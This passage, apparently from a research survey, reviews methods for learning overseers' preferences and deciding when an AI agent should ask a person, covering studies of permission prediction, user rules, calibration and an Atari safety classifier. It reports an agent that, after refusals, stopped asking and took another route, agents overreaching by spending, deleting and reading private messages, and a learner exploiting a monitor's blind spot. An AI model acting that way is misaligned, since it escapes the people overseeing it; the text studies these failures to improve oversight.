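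Jiang and colleagues measured how often general-purpose language models agreed with people's verdicts on the situations used to test Delphi. GPT-4 agreed 79.5% of the time, and GPT-3 60.2%. GPT-3 rose to 82.8% when its prompt included examples of people's judgements, which suggests that an AI rater may do better if it is given some of the overseer's past decisions along with the principles. Delphi agreed 92.8% of the time, but the comparison isn't fair because it had trained on judgements from the same collections. A capable model can therefore differ from people on about one everyday case in five. But GPT-4 dates from 2023 and had no written principles to apply in this test, so its score doesn't establish how well a current model would do with well-written principles.

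Jiang and colleagues also tested a combination of principles and collected judgements. Their hybrid system breaks a description into parts, has Delphi judge each part, and adds verdicts from ten moral rules taken from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill". A solver then keeps the verdicts that fit together best and discards those that conflict with them. For "mass genocide for greater good", Delphi rated the part about achieving a greater good as positive, but the rule against killing and Delphi's own verdict on genocide outweighed it. The hybrid was 3.7% more accurate than Delphi on morally charged trick questions from the public website and 2.0% less accurate on ordinary cases. A developer who mainly wants to avoid rare, severe errors might accept the lower accuracy on ordinary cases. The hybrid also lets developers see which rule or verdict decided the outcome.

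### Inference from how people have arranged the world

Shah and colleagues proposed inferring what people care about from the state of their surroundings, which requires no questions or rules. In their example, Alice asks a household robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention a vase on the most direct path. She has been walking around the room for some time, and the vase is still intact. If she didn't care about it, she would probably have knocked it over by now.

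Suppose the robot's program starts with a 50% probability that Alice cares about the vase. If she cares, the vase is certain to be intact. If she doesn't, there is only a 20% chance that her usual routes would have left it intact. Given an intact vase, the probability that she cares is 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2), or about 83%. If the vase instead stands in a corner she never passes, it would be intact whether or not she cared, so the probability stays at 50%.

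The actual algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, applies this reasoning to many possible sets of preferences. It describes the room through features, such as the number of broken vases, and looks for the weight θ that Alice puts on each one. For any set of weights, it adds up the probability of every past path that could have led to the room's present state, s₀:

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(path | θ), summed over all paths that end in s₀

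The calculation assumes that Alice usually chooses well but is more likely to make mistakes when little is at stake. The algorithm selects the weights that make the present state most likely, then combines them with the reward for the task she set.

Shah and colleagues tested the method in small simulated worlds. They compared it with a robot that only followed the instruction and two robots that penalised side effects. One of these two penalised any change to the features of the room, and the other penalised actions that made possible future states unreachable.

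| Test | Instruction only | Penalise any change | Penalise lost options | Infer from the room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a vase on the path | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Avoid a moving toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Harvest apples without instructions | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Replace the train's battery without instructions | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
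| Avoid a vase far from Alice's route | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

Penalising change failed with the toy train because the train kept moving, so the robot broke it to keep it in place. With inference, the robot could tell wanted changes from unwanted ones. A basket of apples near the trees, for example, was evidence that Alice wanted apples picked. The failure with the distant vase is the corner case from the calculation above. When the robot didn't know where Alice had started, the algorithm considered more routes, including some past the vase, and the robot avoided the vase.

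These worlds were simple, and the researchers supplied the relevant features and the rules for how each world changed. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021) extended the method by sampling possible histories backwards from the present state. It also points out a limit that better simulation can't remove. If Bob's room is messy because he is too busy to clean it, the mess doesn't reveal how tidy he wants it. Shah and colleagues note that people also care about things they did not arrange, such as oxygen in the air.

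The same limits apply to the shared folder. If the manager clears it out every January and the report has survived three clear-outs, the assistant has good evidence that someone wants it. If nobody has ever deleted anything there, the report's survival is very weak evidence, because everyone may have forgotten about it. The assistant can use the folder to decide which deletions to ask about, but usually not to predict the answers.

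### When people disagree

All these methods can produce a single verdict for people who want different things. Users of the same tool differ in what they permit, and the people an action affects may differ even more. Suppose ten colleagues, one of whom wrote the unfinished report, rate two proposals for the shared folder from −10 to +10.

| Proposal | Nine colleagues | The report's author | Average |
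|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the drafts | +3 each | −10 | +1.7 |
| Move the drafts to an archive | +1 each | +5 | +1.4 |

A model that predicts the average gives deletion a favourable score of +1.7. This looks like mild, general approval, but it doesn't show that one person would lose her work.

Reward models trained on choices between two options lose even more information. Nine of the ten prefer deletion to the archive, so the data would contain nine votes to one however much the author stood to lose. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a similar example. A chatbot that advises students on college admissions learns from users who mostly come from wealthier families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training then teaches the chatbot to mention the grants less often, which slightly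 improves the service for most users but badly harms the students who need the money.

The standard training method combines such choices by assuming that people choose option a over option b with probability e<sup>u(a)</sup> / (e<sup>u(a)</sup> + e<sup>u(b)</sup>), where u is the option's score, and finding the scores that best fit the data. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data on evenly sampled pairs and no restriction on the scores, the resulting ranking matches the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often people prefer it to another, averaged over all the alternatives.

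The Borda count can also overrule a majority. Suppose that three people prefer deleting the drafts to archiving them, and archiving them to leaving them alone. Two others rank archiving first, leaving them alone second and deletion last. Deletion beats each alternative by three votes to two, so its average is 60%. Archiving gets 40% against deletion and 100% against leaving the drafts alone, so it wins with an average of 70%. If the developer removes "leave them alone" from the comparisons, deletion wins by 60% to 40%, even though nobody's opinion has changed.

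The Borda count happens to protect the minority in this case, but not in the Pell Grant case. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if disagreement affects every option roughly equally, the ranking will usually match a ranking by average benefit. But no method can guarantee this from comparisons alone, because they do not show how much each person cares. They also warn that raters can gain influence by misreporting their preferences. Following the strongest feelings could also hand control to a few people with extreme views. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) concludes more broadly that every training objective of this kind contains a rule for collective decisions, whether or not the developer chose one. It also cites Dai and Fleisig's point that an election has a fixed list of candidates, while a language model can produce a vast range of outputs and changes as developers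 collect more data.

Siththaranjan and colleagues instead trained models to predict a spread of scores for each output. A wide spread indicates that something missing from the model's input, such as who is judging, strongly affects the verdict. They tested this on a dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful of two chatbot replies and others the more harmless. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on both sets of choices preferred the harmful reply in 25.1% of cases. Their best model, which judged each reply by the low end of its predicted spread, preferred it in 13.4%. That model was slightly less accurate at picking the more helpful reply to harmless prompts, at 66.2% compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. They only compared scores for existing replies, so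 the test does not show whether a chatbot trained on the cautious scores would learn new ways to exploit them. In the folder example, judging by the low end would favour the archive, because the lowest rating for deletion is −10.

A spread of ratings shows that people disagree, but not who disagrees. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) therefore predicts each person's rating separately. Its system is trained on thousands of people's ratings of how toxic online comments were, and it bases its predictions on each person's past ratings and characteristics such as gender, race and politics. A developer specifies the make-up of a 12-person jury, for example that half should be women. The system repeatedly draws matching raters from the data, predicts how each would rate a new comment, and combines the results. It can also find the smallest change to the jury's make-up that would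 reverse the verdict.

On a scale from 0 to 4, jury learning's predictions were off by 0.61 on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard model that gives one answer for everyone. A version given only people's group characteristics was off by 0.81, so much of the improvement came from learning how individuals differ from others in their group. The standard model did especially badly for Black raters, with an error of 1.12, compared with 0.65 for jury learning.

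Gordon and colleagues also asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries, and could analyse the choices of 16. The moderators' juries had 2.9 times as many non-white members as the original data implied, and changed the verdict on 14% of comments. Those changes were improvements only if one accepts the moderators' choice of jurors. The predicted jurors don't talk to each other, so none can raise a fact the others have missed. The method works only if the developer has recorded who gave each rating and the people with most at stake are among the raters. For the shared folder, the developer could require a jury seat for the author of any file the assistant wants to delete.

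## Collecting people's decisions and predicting new ones

To include the author of the unfinished report in a predicted jury, a developer needs records of how she, or people like her, decided in the past. To build a model that stands in for a single overseer, the developer needs records from that overseer. The office manager could supply a log of the requests she allowed or refused, a written statement of how she likes things done, the rules she set before the assistant started work, and the corrections she made afterwards. All four contain some information about her considered judgement, but each can mislead in a different way.

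### How each kind of record misleads

Past decisions come from the situations the model will have to work in, but a click shows only that someone allowed an action, not why. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about how they handle requests from AI agents, then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. Just under half (47.7%) said they read requests carefully. A third said they skim them, a third said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% said they approve by default. One interviewee said they often approved without much thought when rushing to finish something. These are volunteers describing their own behaviour, so the true level of care may be lower. Salerno and colleagues warn developers not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference, since it may come from fatigue or a deadline.

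Refusals are also ambiguous. If the manager stops the assistant from deleting the drafts, she may object to deletion, or she may want the drafts left where they are. The log contains the same refusal in both cases, so a model trained on it has no basis for predicting whether she would approve of the assistant moving the drafts to another folder. One of the interviewees refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. It then stopped asking and took a different approach, and the interviewee could not tell whether that approach respected the limits they had tried to set.

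A written statement can cover requests the overseer has never faced, but people don't always act as they say they do. A rule written in advance is more exact, but the overseer has to choose it without seeing the cases it will apply to.

One advantage of corrections is that the overseer has seen at least part of the result, but people correct only the mistakes they notice. In the survey, 52.3% of practitioners said they check the result once the agent has finished. The manager who is pleased with her tidy folder would not correct the deletion of a report she doesn't know is missing. Unnecessary refusals can also go uncorrected, because a blocked action leaves no result to inspect.

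### Learning from past decisions and similar users

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, tested how well a model can predict a person's permission decisions from earlier ones. They asked 205 people in the US to imagine training a personal assistant. In each scenario, the assistant needed data to complete a task, such as passport details to book a flight. For each piece of data, participants chose whether to always share it, share it this once, withhold it this once, or never share it.

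Their system combines two methods. The first gives a language model (OpenAI's o3-mini) a description of the user, including age range, education and attitudes to privacy, along with the user's past decisions. The record of each decision includes the task, the tool requesting data, the type of data and the user's answer. The language model predicts whether the user would allow a new request and outputs a confidence level.

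The second method, collaborative filtering, predicts a person's decisions from those of people who have decided similarly. Suppose Priya and Tom both let the assistant use their calendars and both refused to share their bank details. Priya also refused to share a passport scan, but Tom hasn't been asked for one. Collaborative filtering predicts that he would refuse too. In Wu and colleagues' version, the program gives every person and every request a list of numbers, then repeatedly averages each list with the lists linked to it by past decisions. People who decide alike end up with similar lists. The program then multiplies a person's numbers by the matching numbers for a request, adds the results, and predicts "allow" if the total exceeds a cutoff.

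Collaborative filtering relies on past decisions, so it can't handle a type of data that nobody has decided on yet. The language model can still make a prediction from the wording of the request. Wu and colleagues therefore added confident recommendations from collaborative filtering to the language model's prompt. Adding the uncertain recommendations as well made the predictions worse.

The combined system predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly, compared with 84.4% for the language model alone and 83.3% for collaborative filtering alone. Using similar users' decisions added less than one percentage point to the language model's accuracy. Participants allowed 5,244 of the 7,563 requests in the test, so a program that always answered "allow" would have scored 69.3%. The combined system made roughly 1,130 errors. About 350 would have shared data the user had refused to share, and about 780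 would have withheld data the user had agreed to share.

When the system acted only on predictions with a confidence of at least 0.91, its accuracy rose to 94.4%, but it decided only 25.9% of requests. Out of 1,000 requests, it would decide 259, get about 15 of those wrong, and leave 741 for the user. Sparing people a quarter of their decisions is useful but far from automating permissions.

With no past decisions, the system was 66.9% accurate, slightly worse than always answering "allow". But accuracy is a poor guide here, because always allowing would share everything the user wanted withheld. The table shows two kinds of error separately, for increasing amounts of each user's history. One task often involves several pieces of data, so a history of one to four tasks usually contains more decisions than tasks.

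| Past tasks in the user's history | Share of refused requests the system would allow | Share of allowed requests the system would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.6% | 34.3% |
| 1–4 | 25.4% | 20.9% |
| 2–8 | 21.2% | 16.4% |
| 3–12 | 18.7% | 15.3% |
| 4–16 | 15.2% | 14.8% |

The first one to four tasks raised accuracy by 10.8 points, to 77.7%. Most of that gain came from the system refusing fewer requests that people would have allowed. It needed more history to improve as much on the requests people had refused, which are usually more important to get right.

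Accuracy also varied widely between users. The system was right every time for 12.7% of them, but only 49.0% of the time for one person. That person shared freely for travel, health and household tasks but refused for social, financial and shopping ones, so the system made mistakes when it used their history from one group of tasks to predict decisions in the other. The language model also tended to follow collaborative filtering, which draws on other users' decisions, even when its recommendation was wrong. This makes the method riskiest for people with unusual views, such as the one colleague in ten who would lose her work.

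Wu and colleagues counted only "always" and "never" as decisions to predict. When a task needed the data, participants gave one of these answers about 45% of the time on average, and otherwise asked to decide again next time. The researchers also dropped people who gave these answers in fewer than five scenarios, which left 181 participants. The 85.1% accuracy therefore applies to decisions that people were already willing to hand over. Accuracy on the rest, which may include many of the harder cases, could well be lower.

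### Learning from a written statement

Answering a few general questions takes less effort than making dozens of decisions. Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, tested whether a short statement is enough for a language model to manage smartphone permissions. They analysed responses from 307 people in the US and UK. Each wrote a privacy statement by answering four questions, for instance about which information they considered sensitive and when they would trade privacy for convenience. This took the median participant about eight minutes.

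The whole survey took about half an hour. Participants then decided whether various well-known apps should have access to the camera, contacts, location and other resources, which produced 14,682 decisions.

Groschupp and colleagues first tested six language models without the statements. Each model's answers matched the majority's choice on between 75% and 86% of the 111 requests. They matched individuals' decisions much less often, because a majority can be narrow. If 60% of people refuse a request, a model that also refuses it agrees with the majority but contradicts the other 40%. GPT-4o and Mistral Medium 3, the two models the team studied further, matched about two-thirds of individual decisions. Mistral's answers matched only 27% of one participant's decisions.

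Adding each person's statement raised agreement from 66.5% to 70.4% for GPT-4o, and from 67.4% to 69.9% for Mistral. Agreement rose by more than 50 percentage points for some people and fell by as many as 33 for others, and the lowest individual agreement fell to 17%. The statements worked best for people with simple, strong views who acted on them. One participant wrote "I grant all permissions an app wants/needs" and did so. Among the ten people whose agreement fell most, some had written permissive statements and then refused many requests, or the reverse. Others had balanced views that gave the model little basis for predicting their decisions.

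Groschupp and colleagues also tried adding eight of each person's decisions to the prompt. Agreement fell by about one point, whereas in Wu and colleagues' study a little history helped a great deal. The two results are only loosely comparable, since the tasks and models differed and Groschupp's participants had already supplied a statement. The examples made the model more cautious, so it less often allowed what people had refused but more often refused what they had allowed. Adding written corrections raised agreement by only one point for the 71 people who gave specific feedback on the model's decisions.

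### Rules written in advance

Instead of predicting people's decisions, a developer could ask them to set the rules themselves. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the day's tasks and seven were overreach, going beyond what the user had requested. The overreach included buying $12 travel insurance, permanently deleting an old timesheet and reading private messages.

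One group approved or refused every action. A second group worked with a model that allowed eight actions itself and passed the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

| Design | Participants | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked | Overreach approved when prompted |
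|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 34 | 18.0 | 60% | 40% |
| Model reviews first | 44 | 10.0 | 54% | 46% |
| Rules set in advance | 35 | 10.9 | 40% | 67% |

After adjustment for differences between actions and for their order, the people who wrote rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who approved every action. They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with model review, but this difference was not statistically significant once Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

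Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day, and they then approved most of the overreach. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead, participants had approved 133 by hand, and only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. The breadth of the categories explains some of the reluctance to commit to a fixed rule, since "never delete" would also have stopped the assistant from clearing junk mail. But it can't explain why 23 of 35 people chose "ask" for private information. Every action in that category was overreach, so "never" would not have blocked any legitimate action, although participants did not know in advance which cases would come up.

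It is less clear why they approved more overreach than the other groups. Some had already used "never" to block the actions they most objected to, so the actions they were still asked about would have been more acceptable. This can't explain the whole gap, because the group blocked less overreach even when automatic blocks are counted. Yan also added people to this group after random assignment had ended. The gap was slightly larger among those assigned at random, although only 16 of them had written rules.

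People also sometimes welcome overreach. When the assistant asked to call the airport to confirm a flight, 98 of the 109 people who saw the request agreed. Some of what Yan counts as weaker protection may have been help that people were glad to accept, but we can't tell how much from a study in which no real money or messages were at stake.

The "ask" rules show which decisions people want to keep, but they contain no answer for an approval model to predict. Even a clear earlier answer may not match the later decision. Before the simulated day, Yan had asked participants about similar actions. In 56 cases, a participant who had answered "never" later received a request for that action under an "ask" rule, and they approved 24 of these requests.

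### Updating the model as people work

Hedwig (Shukla, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is a programming agent that combines several of these records and keeps learning from them. It separates firm limits from softer guidance. If a developer forbids changes to a certain folder, the software blocks them, whatever the language model decides. Preferences such as reusing existing code go into the language model's prompt when they are relevant, along with past corrections.

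A separate, much simpler program decides when the agent should stop and check with the developer. It describes each proposed action with 13 numbers, including the size of the change, the number of earlier refusals and whether the action affects security. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results to get z, and converts z into a probability of approval:

p = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−z</sup>)

After each decision, the program adjusts its weights. In the standard form of this method, each weight changes by a small step size × (d − p) × x, where d is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal, p is the predicted probability of approval, and x is the number the weight multiplies. If p is 0.7, the step size is 0.1 and x is 1, a refusal lowers the weight by 0.07 and an approval raises it by 0.03. Repeated approvals of similar changes therefore lead to fewer interruptions. The developer can also withdraw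 trust from one area of the project without erasing everything else the program has learned.

Shukla and colleagues tested Hedwig on 11 changes to a small program, with invented developers. For a cautious developer, a language model judged that four changes needed a check-in. Hedwig stopped for all four and for two others. Claude Code, working from written instructions, stopped for only two of the four, even though the instructions explicitly covered the other two. For a permissive developer, Hedwig interrupted four times unnecessarily, and Claude Code never interrupted. Each condition was run only once, so the test illustrates Hedwig's design but is weak evidence that it works better.

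By the paper's definition, increasing a learned weight makes automatic approval more likely. Yet the weight on risky kinds of change rose for the cautious developer, who refused such changes, and fell for the permissive one. Other weights, such as the one on earlier refusals, may have compensated, but the result makes the program's decisions harder to explain to the person it serves.

A more serious problem is that Hedwig treats an approval rate of 90% or more as a preference for fewer check-ins. Users of Claude Code accept well over 90% of prompts, so a typical user would cross that threshold whether they trusted the agent or had stopped reading. Hedwig also records how carefully developers review changes, which might help distinguish trust from inattention, but none of the invented developers in its test approved out of fatigue, so the test could not show whether it helps. If Hedwig mistook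 fatigue for trust, the agent would ask a tired overseer less often and have fewer chances to detect wrong predictions.

### Why a closer fit can be less safe

Personalisation makes a model more like one user, including in the user's mistakes. Wu and colleagues compared participants' choices with a list of the data each task needed, and found that 97.0% of participants shared something unnecessary at least once. Participants shared unnecessary data about 78% of the time when the assistant requested it and they believed it was needed. A model that predicted those choices perfectly would share the same unnecessary data.

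Groschupp and colleagues marked six requests as ones that a user should refuse, because access had no apparent benefit or was unrelated to what the user was doing. Participants nevertheless allowed 45% of them. GPT-4o, with each participant's statement in its prompt, allowed about 13%. If it matched participants perfectly on these requests, it would allow more than three times as many. Participants may have trusted these apps because they were well known, and the researchers themselves decided which requests should be refused. Still, where its decisions differed from theirs, the model protected participants from requests that they had little reason to grant.

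Across all requests, personalising the models with users' statements reduced how often they allowed something the user had refused, from 16.4% to 10.4% of decisions for GPT-4o and from 10.1% to 6.4% for Mistral. But on the six requests that users should refuse, Mistral's rate doubled from 4.4% to 8.8%. Groschupp and colleagues found that a personalised model may grant access that the general one would deny, particularly for people with very permissive statements. Someone who writes that they rarely worry about privacy may still object to a particular request, which the model then allows because of the general statement.

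A developer can limit this by letting a person's records make the model stricter than a common standard, but not looser on serious matters. For example, the manager could teach the assistant to ask before moving files, but the assistant would still ask before deleting the only copy of a document, however many quick approvals the manager had given. Some people would get interruptions they don't want, and whoever sets the standard would have more power over them.

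### Decisions people made or decisions they endorse

A developer therefore has to choose between copying the decisions people made and copying the ones they endorse on review. Copying the decisions as made, including careless clicks, leaves the overseer's authority intact because nobody else claims to know better what the overseer wants. Endorsed decisions should be closer to considered judgement, but they depend on how the developer conducts the review.

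Groschupp and colleagues collected a small set of endorsed decisions by showing people some of GPT-4o's choices and the reasons it gave. In 611 cases, the user and the model had originally disagreed about whether to grant access. On review, users preferred the model's choice in 49% of these cases, rejected it in 42% and were unsure in 9%. They were much more willing to become stricter than more permissive. They favoured the model's refusal in 60% of reviews where they had chosen to allow every such request, but favoured its decision to allow access in only 27% of reviews where they had refused.

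This suggests that people would not defend many of their first decisions. But participants saw an argument for only one side, and Groschupp and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish correct explanations from merely persuasive ones. If a developer trained a model on these reviews, the model could win agreement by writing more persuasive arguments for its existing choices. A fairer review would present the relevant facts without revealing which choice the model made, or give the best case for each option.

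The review also needs to include cases where the model and the user agreed. Participants endorsed 99.4% of those, but both can be wrong when they agree. Groschupp and colleagues estimated the model's success by counting the cases where it matched the user and the disagreements where other evidence favoured the model. This gives 93.5% on the six requests that users should refuse, although the model refused them only 86.5% of the time. The seven-point difference comes from cases where both the user and the model allowed the request.

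A later answer is not always more considered than an earlier one. The people in Yan's study who first said "never" and then approved had more detail the second time, but they were also working through a stream of prompts. A developer could store both answers with the circumstances of each, and ask again if they conflict. In the shared folder example, the value of asking again would depend on what the manager sees. If the assistant explains that the 60 drafts are outdated, she may well stand by her original click, because neither the request nor the explanation mentions that one of them is the only copy of a colleague's report.

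## Deciding which cases go to a person

The office manager can't check every change the assistant makes, but she might have checked the 60 drafts properly if the system had interrupted her for that and little else. An approval model that can defer either allows each action, blocks it, or passes it to a person. To choose well, it needs a reliable probability that the action is harmful and an estimate of how much a person's review would help.

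### Calibration and deferral

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. The overseer should approve about 90% of the actions to which the model gives a 90% chance of approval. Developers check this by sorting past predictions into bands of confidence and comparing the average confidence in each band with the share of its predictions that were right. The expected calibration error is the average gap between the two, weighted by the number of predictions in each band.

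A calibrated model can still be useless for deciding which cases to defer to a person. In Wu and colleagues' study of data sharing, people allowed 69.3% of the test requests. A model that gave every request a 69.3% chance of approval would be perfectly calibrated, but its predictions would not help choose which requests to defer. Deferral also requires the model to be less confident in the cases it gets wrong.

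Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, had eight language models predict recorded human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan, and then choose between acting on the prediction and passing the case to a person. They inferred each model's confidence from how often it passed cases on. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, appeared well calibrated, with an average confidence of 80% and an accuracy of 78%. But its confidence was as much as 38 percentage points too low for some groups of loan applications, and up to 27 points too high for some groups of online comments it had to classify as toxic or not. Overconfidence is the dangerous error, and the eight models were overconfident in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and type of case.

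### When asking is worth the cost

Suppose an action has a chance q of being harmful, and would do harm H. If the system approves it automatically, the expected harm is qH. Asking a person costs c, mostly in time and attention. The person also misses a share m of harmful actions, so an expected harm of qmH remains after the review. Asking is better than automatic approval when c + qmH is less than qH, or:

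c < q(1 − m)H

The right-hand side is the harm that the review can be expected to prevent. Dividing by (1 − m)H gives the lowest probability of harm at which the system should ask:

q > c / ((1 − m)H)

In the shared folder example, suppose asking takes one minute of the manager's time (c) and rewriting a lost report takes 1,000 minutes, or about two working days (H). These figures are invented, and real ones are hard to estimate. If the manager misses 10% of harmful actions, the threshold is 1/900, so the assistant should ask whenever the chance of harm, q, is above about 0.11%. If she is inattentive and catches only 13.6%, m is 0.864 and the threshold rises to about 0.74%. An action with a 0.5% chance of harm is then no longer worth asking about, even though it is as dangerous as before, because her review prevents too little harm to justify the interruption.

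The assistant could also block the action. Suppose a needless block wastes 20 minutes, and the manager never refuses a harmless action when asked. Asking is then better than blocking when 1 + 1,000qm is less than 20(1 − q). If she is attentive, the assistant should ask about actions with a q between 0.11% and about 16%, allow those below that range, and block those above it. If she catches only 13.6% of harmful actions, the range shrinks to between 0.74% and about 2.1%, so the assistant should both allow and block more actions without asking her.

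DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju derive a simpler version of the rule, in which the agent should pass a case to a person when the agent's probability of being right is below 1 − c/H. With the same values of c and H, this threshold is 99.9%. They treat the person's answer as correct by definition, which amounts to setting m to zero.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule applies to one question at a time and treats m as fixed, although people become less careful as questions accumulate. Suppose the assistant takes 1,000 actions, ten with a 5% chance of harm and 990 with a 0.2% chance. If the manager is attentive, every action is above the 0.11% threshold. Questions and expected harm would then total 1,248 minutes if the assistant asked about every action, compared with 2,480 if it asked about none. But if 1,000 questions tire her until she misses 86.4% of harmful actions, the total is about 3,140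 minutes, which is worse than never asking. If the assistant asks about only the ten riskiest actions, while she is still attentive, the total is 2,040 minutes.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats attention as a limited budget in this way. In its demonstration, safety was highest when the system passed only some actions to reviewers. The paper also reports that reviewers of 125 agent actions agreed only moderately on which were risky, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52. Kappa is 0 when people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. A developer who estimates q from such labels has to decide whose idea of harm q refers to.

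Several agents may also compete for the same person's attention. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) recommends that one central system coordinate their questions and charge each agent for the attention it uses. When attention is scarce, agents using this method ask less and search for missing information themselves. The paper's model treats the person's answers as always correct, so it leaves out the fatigue that makes scarce attention dangerous.

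A person's answer about one case can also be useful for others. If the assistant never asks about actions it considers safe, nobody finds out when its estimate of q is wrong for them. A developer can send a small random sample of these actions to a person, much as Christiano's training procedure set aside 1% of proposals for possible review. The sample can also reveal changes in what the overseer wants.

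A developer may have to sort actions into broad classes instead of calculating exact values for each one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends matching human intervention to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, and relaxing approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. Reversibility lowers H, since a deletion that the manager can undo next week does her little harm. Evidence of reliability should lower q, but only if it comes from checked results rather than hurried approvals.

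### An early handover in Atari games

A model can estimate q only if it has learned what harmful actions look like, which is difficult when they are rare. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) ran into this problem in *Trial without Error*, an early test of handing decisions from a person to a model. A researcher watched a program learn to play an Atari game, which ran slowly enough for the researcher to react. When the program was about to do something catastrophic, the researcher blocked the action, and the system substituted a safe one and penalised the program. After about four and a half hours, the team trained a classifier, called the Blocker, to imitate the researcher's decisions. The Blocker then took over permanently, and the program kept learning at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

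Nothing in these games is truly catastrophic, so the team chose an event in each to count as a catastrophe. These were moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner, usually by touching the Coyote. With no oversight, the programs caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game.

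With the person and then the Blocker in charge, there were no catastrophes in Pong or Space Invaders, and the programs still learned to play well. The Pong Blocker also stopped every attempt by other programs to enter the forbidden zone, including one trained to seek it out. In Road Runner, deaths per frame fell from 0.005 to 0.0001. Saunders and colleagues wanted to prevent every catastrophe, so they counted this as only a partial success.

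An earlier Road Runner Blocker had failed more seriously. The program could earn more points by dying at the right moment and replaying part of the first level than by playing the second. The Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the program learned to wait for the Coyote in the top right corner, which the Blocker failed to recognise as dangerous. The death rate rose almost to the level without oversight. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting errors in the 20,000 labelled frames and retrained the Blocker, which cut the average death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame.

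This failure undermines a threshold based on past cases. Repeated attempts select for the classifier's errors, so false approvals will be much more common than in the data the person labelled. If the classifier gives them high confidence scores, deferral won't send them to a person.

Penalties alone, without the Blocker, worked worse. Programs that lost points for catastrophes but could still cause them kept causing some. In Pong, the program learned to avoid the forbidden zone but later forgot, so it had to enter the zone again to relearn this. The attempts stopped only when the researchers turned off further learning and made the program always choose the action it rated highest.

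Saunders and colleagues estimated the human time needed as:

C = t × ρ × N

Here t is the time a person takes to judge one observation, ρ is the number of observations for each catastrophic one, and N is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, so C was a little over four hours. As an agent gets safer, ρ rises, and training a model to catch the agent's remaining mistakes takes more labour. Once the Pong agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, ρ was about 100,000. If the person had started with that agent, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days.

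The formula assumes that the person watches everything. One remedy is to have a program attempt catastrophes while the person is watching, which lowers ρ. Another is to let the person leave during familiar situations and call them back when something new appears. As Saunders and colleagues point out, the program that decides when to call must never miss a new kind of catastrophe, so it needs the ability that the Road Runner Blocker lacked. Later robotics work has nevertheless moved in this direction. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), earlier systems generally left the operator to monitor the robot and decide when to step in. In its design, a learned agent decides when to intervene, what correction to make and when to hand back control, while a person can still take over as a backstop.

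### Setting the threshold from data

Developers could avoid collecting many labels by relying on a language model's own judgment of when to ask a person. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's results suggest that this judgment varies widely between models and has little to do with how bad a mistake is compared with an unnecessary question. They told each model how accurate a simple prediction was for the type of case at hand, and found the accuracy at which the model handed half of its cases to a person. This was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano. GPT-5-mini's threshold would suit someone for whom a mistake is about twice as bad as being asked a question, and GPT-5-nano's would suit someone for whom it is about 11 times as bad. According to the fitted trend, two other models would have handed over more than half of their cases even if the prediction were 100% accurate.

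Some models chose better when the prompt said how bad a wrong answer was compared with asking. When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju added that a wrong answer was four times as bad, which makes 75% the right threshold for acting, GPT-5-mini's share of correct choices between acting and asking rose from 64.7% to 75.8%. It reached 87.1% when the model also reasoned at greater length. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model from Alibaba, improved from 62.0% to 78.8% with both changes but barely at all with either one alone. Training it on worked examples of the calculation brought it to 100%, including on a type of task absent from the training, but the prompt still supplied the accuracy figure. The model had learned to apply the rule but not to estimate how likely it was to be wrong. Without the figure, it made one up and chose correctly about 84% of the time.

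A developer can instead measure how often a model agrees with people at each level of confidence. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, a paper presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, use a small labelled sample to set a threshold with a statistical guarantee. Their judge is a language model that predicts which of two texts most people would prefer. The procedure works as follows:

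1. The developer chooses a target, such as 90% agreement with people, and an acceptable chance that the procedure will miss it, such as 10%.
2. People label about 500 cases, and the judge gives a verdict and a confidence level for each.
3. Starting with a threshold close to 100%, the developer counts how often the judge disagrees with people among the cases above it.
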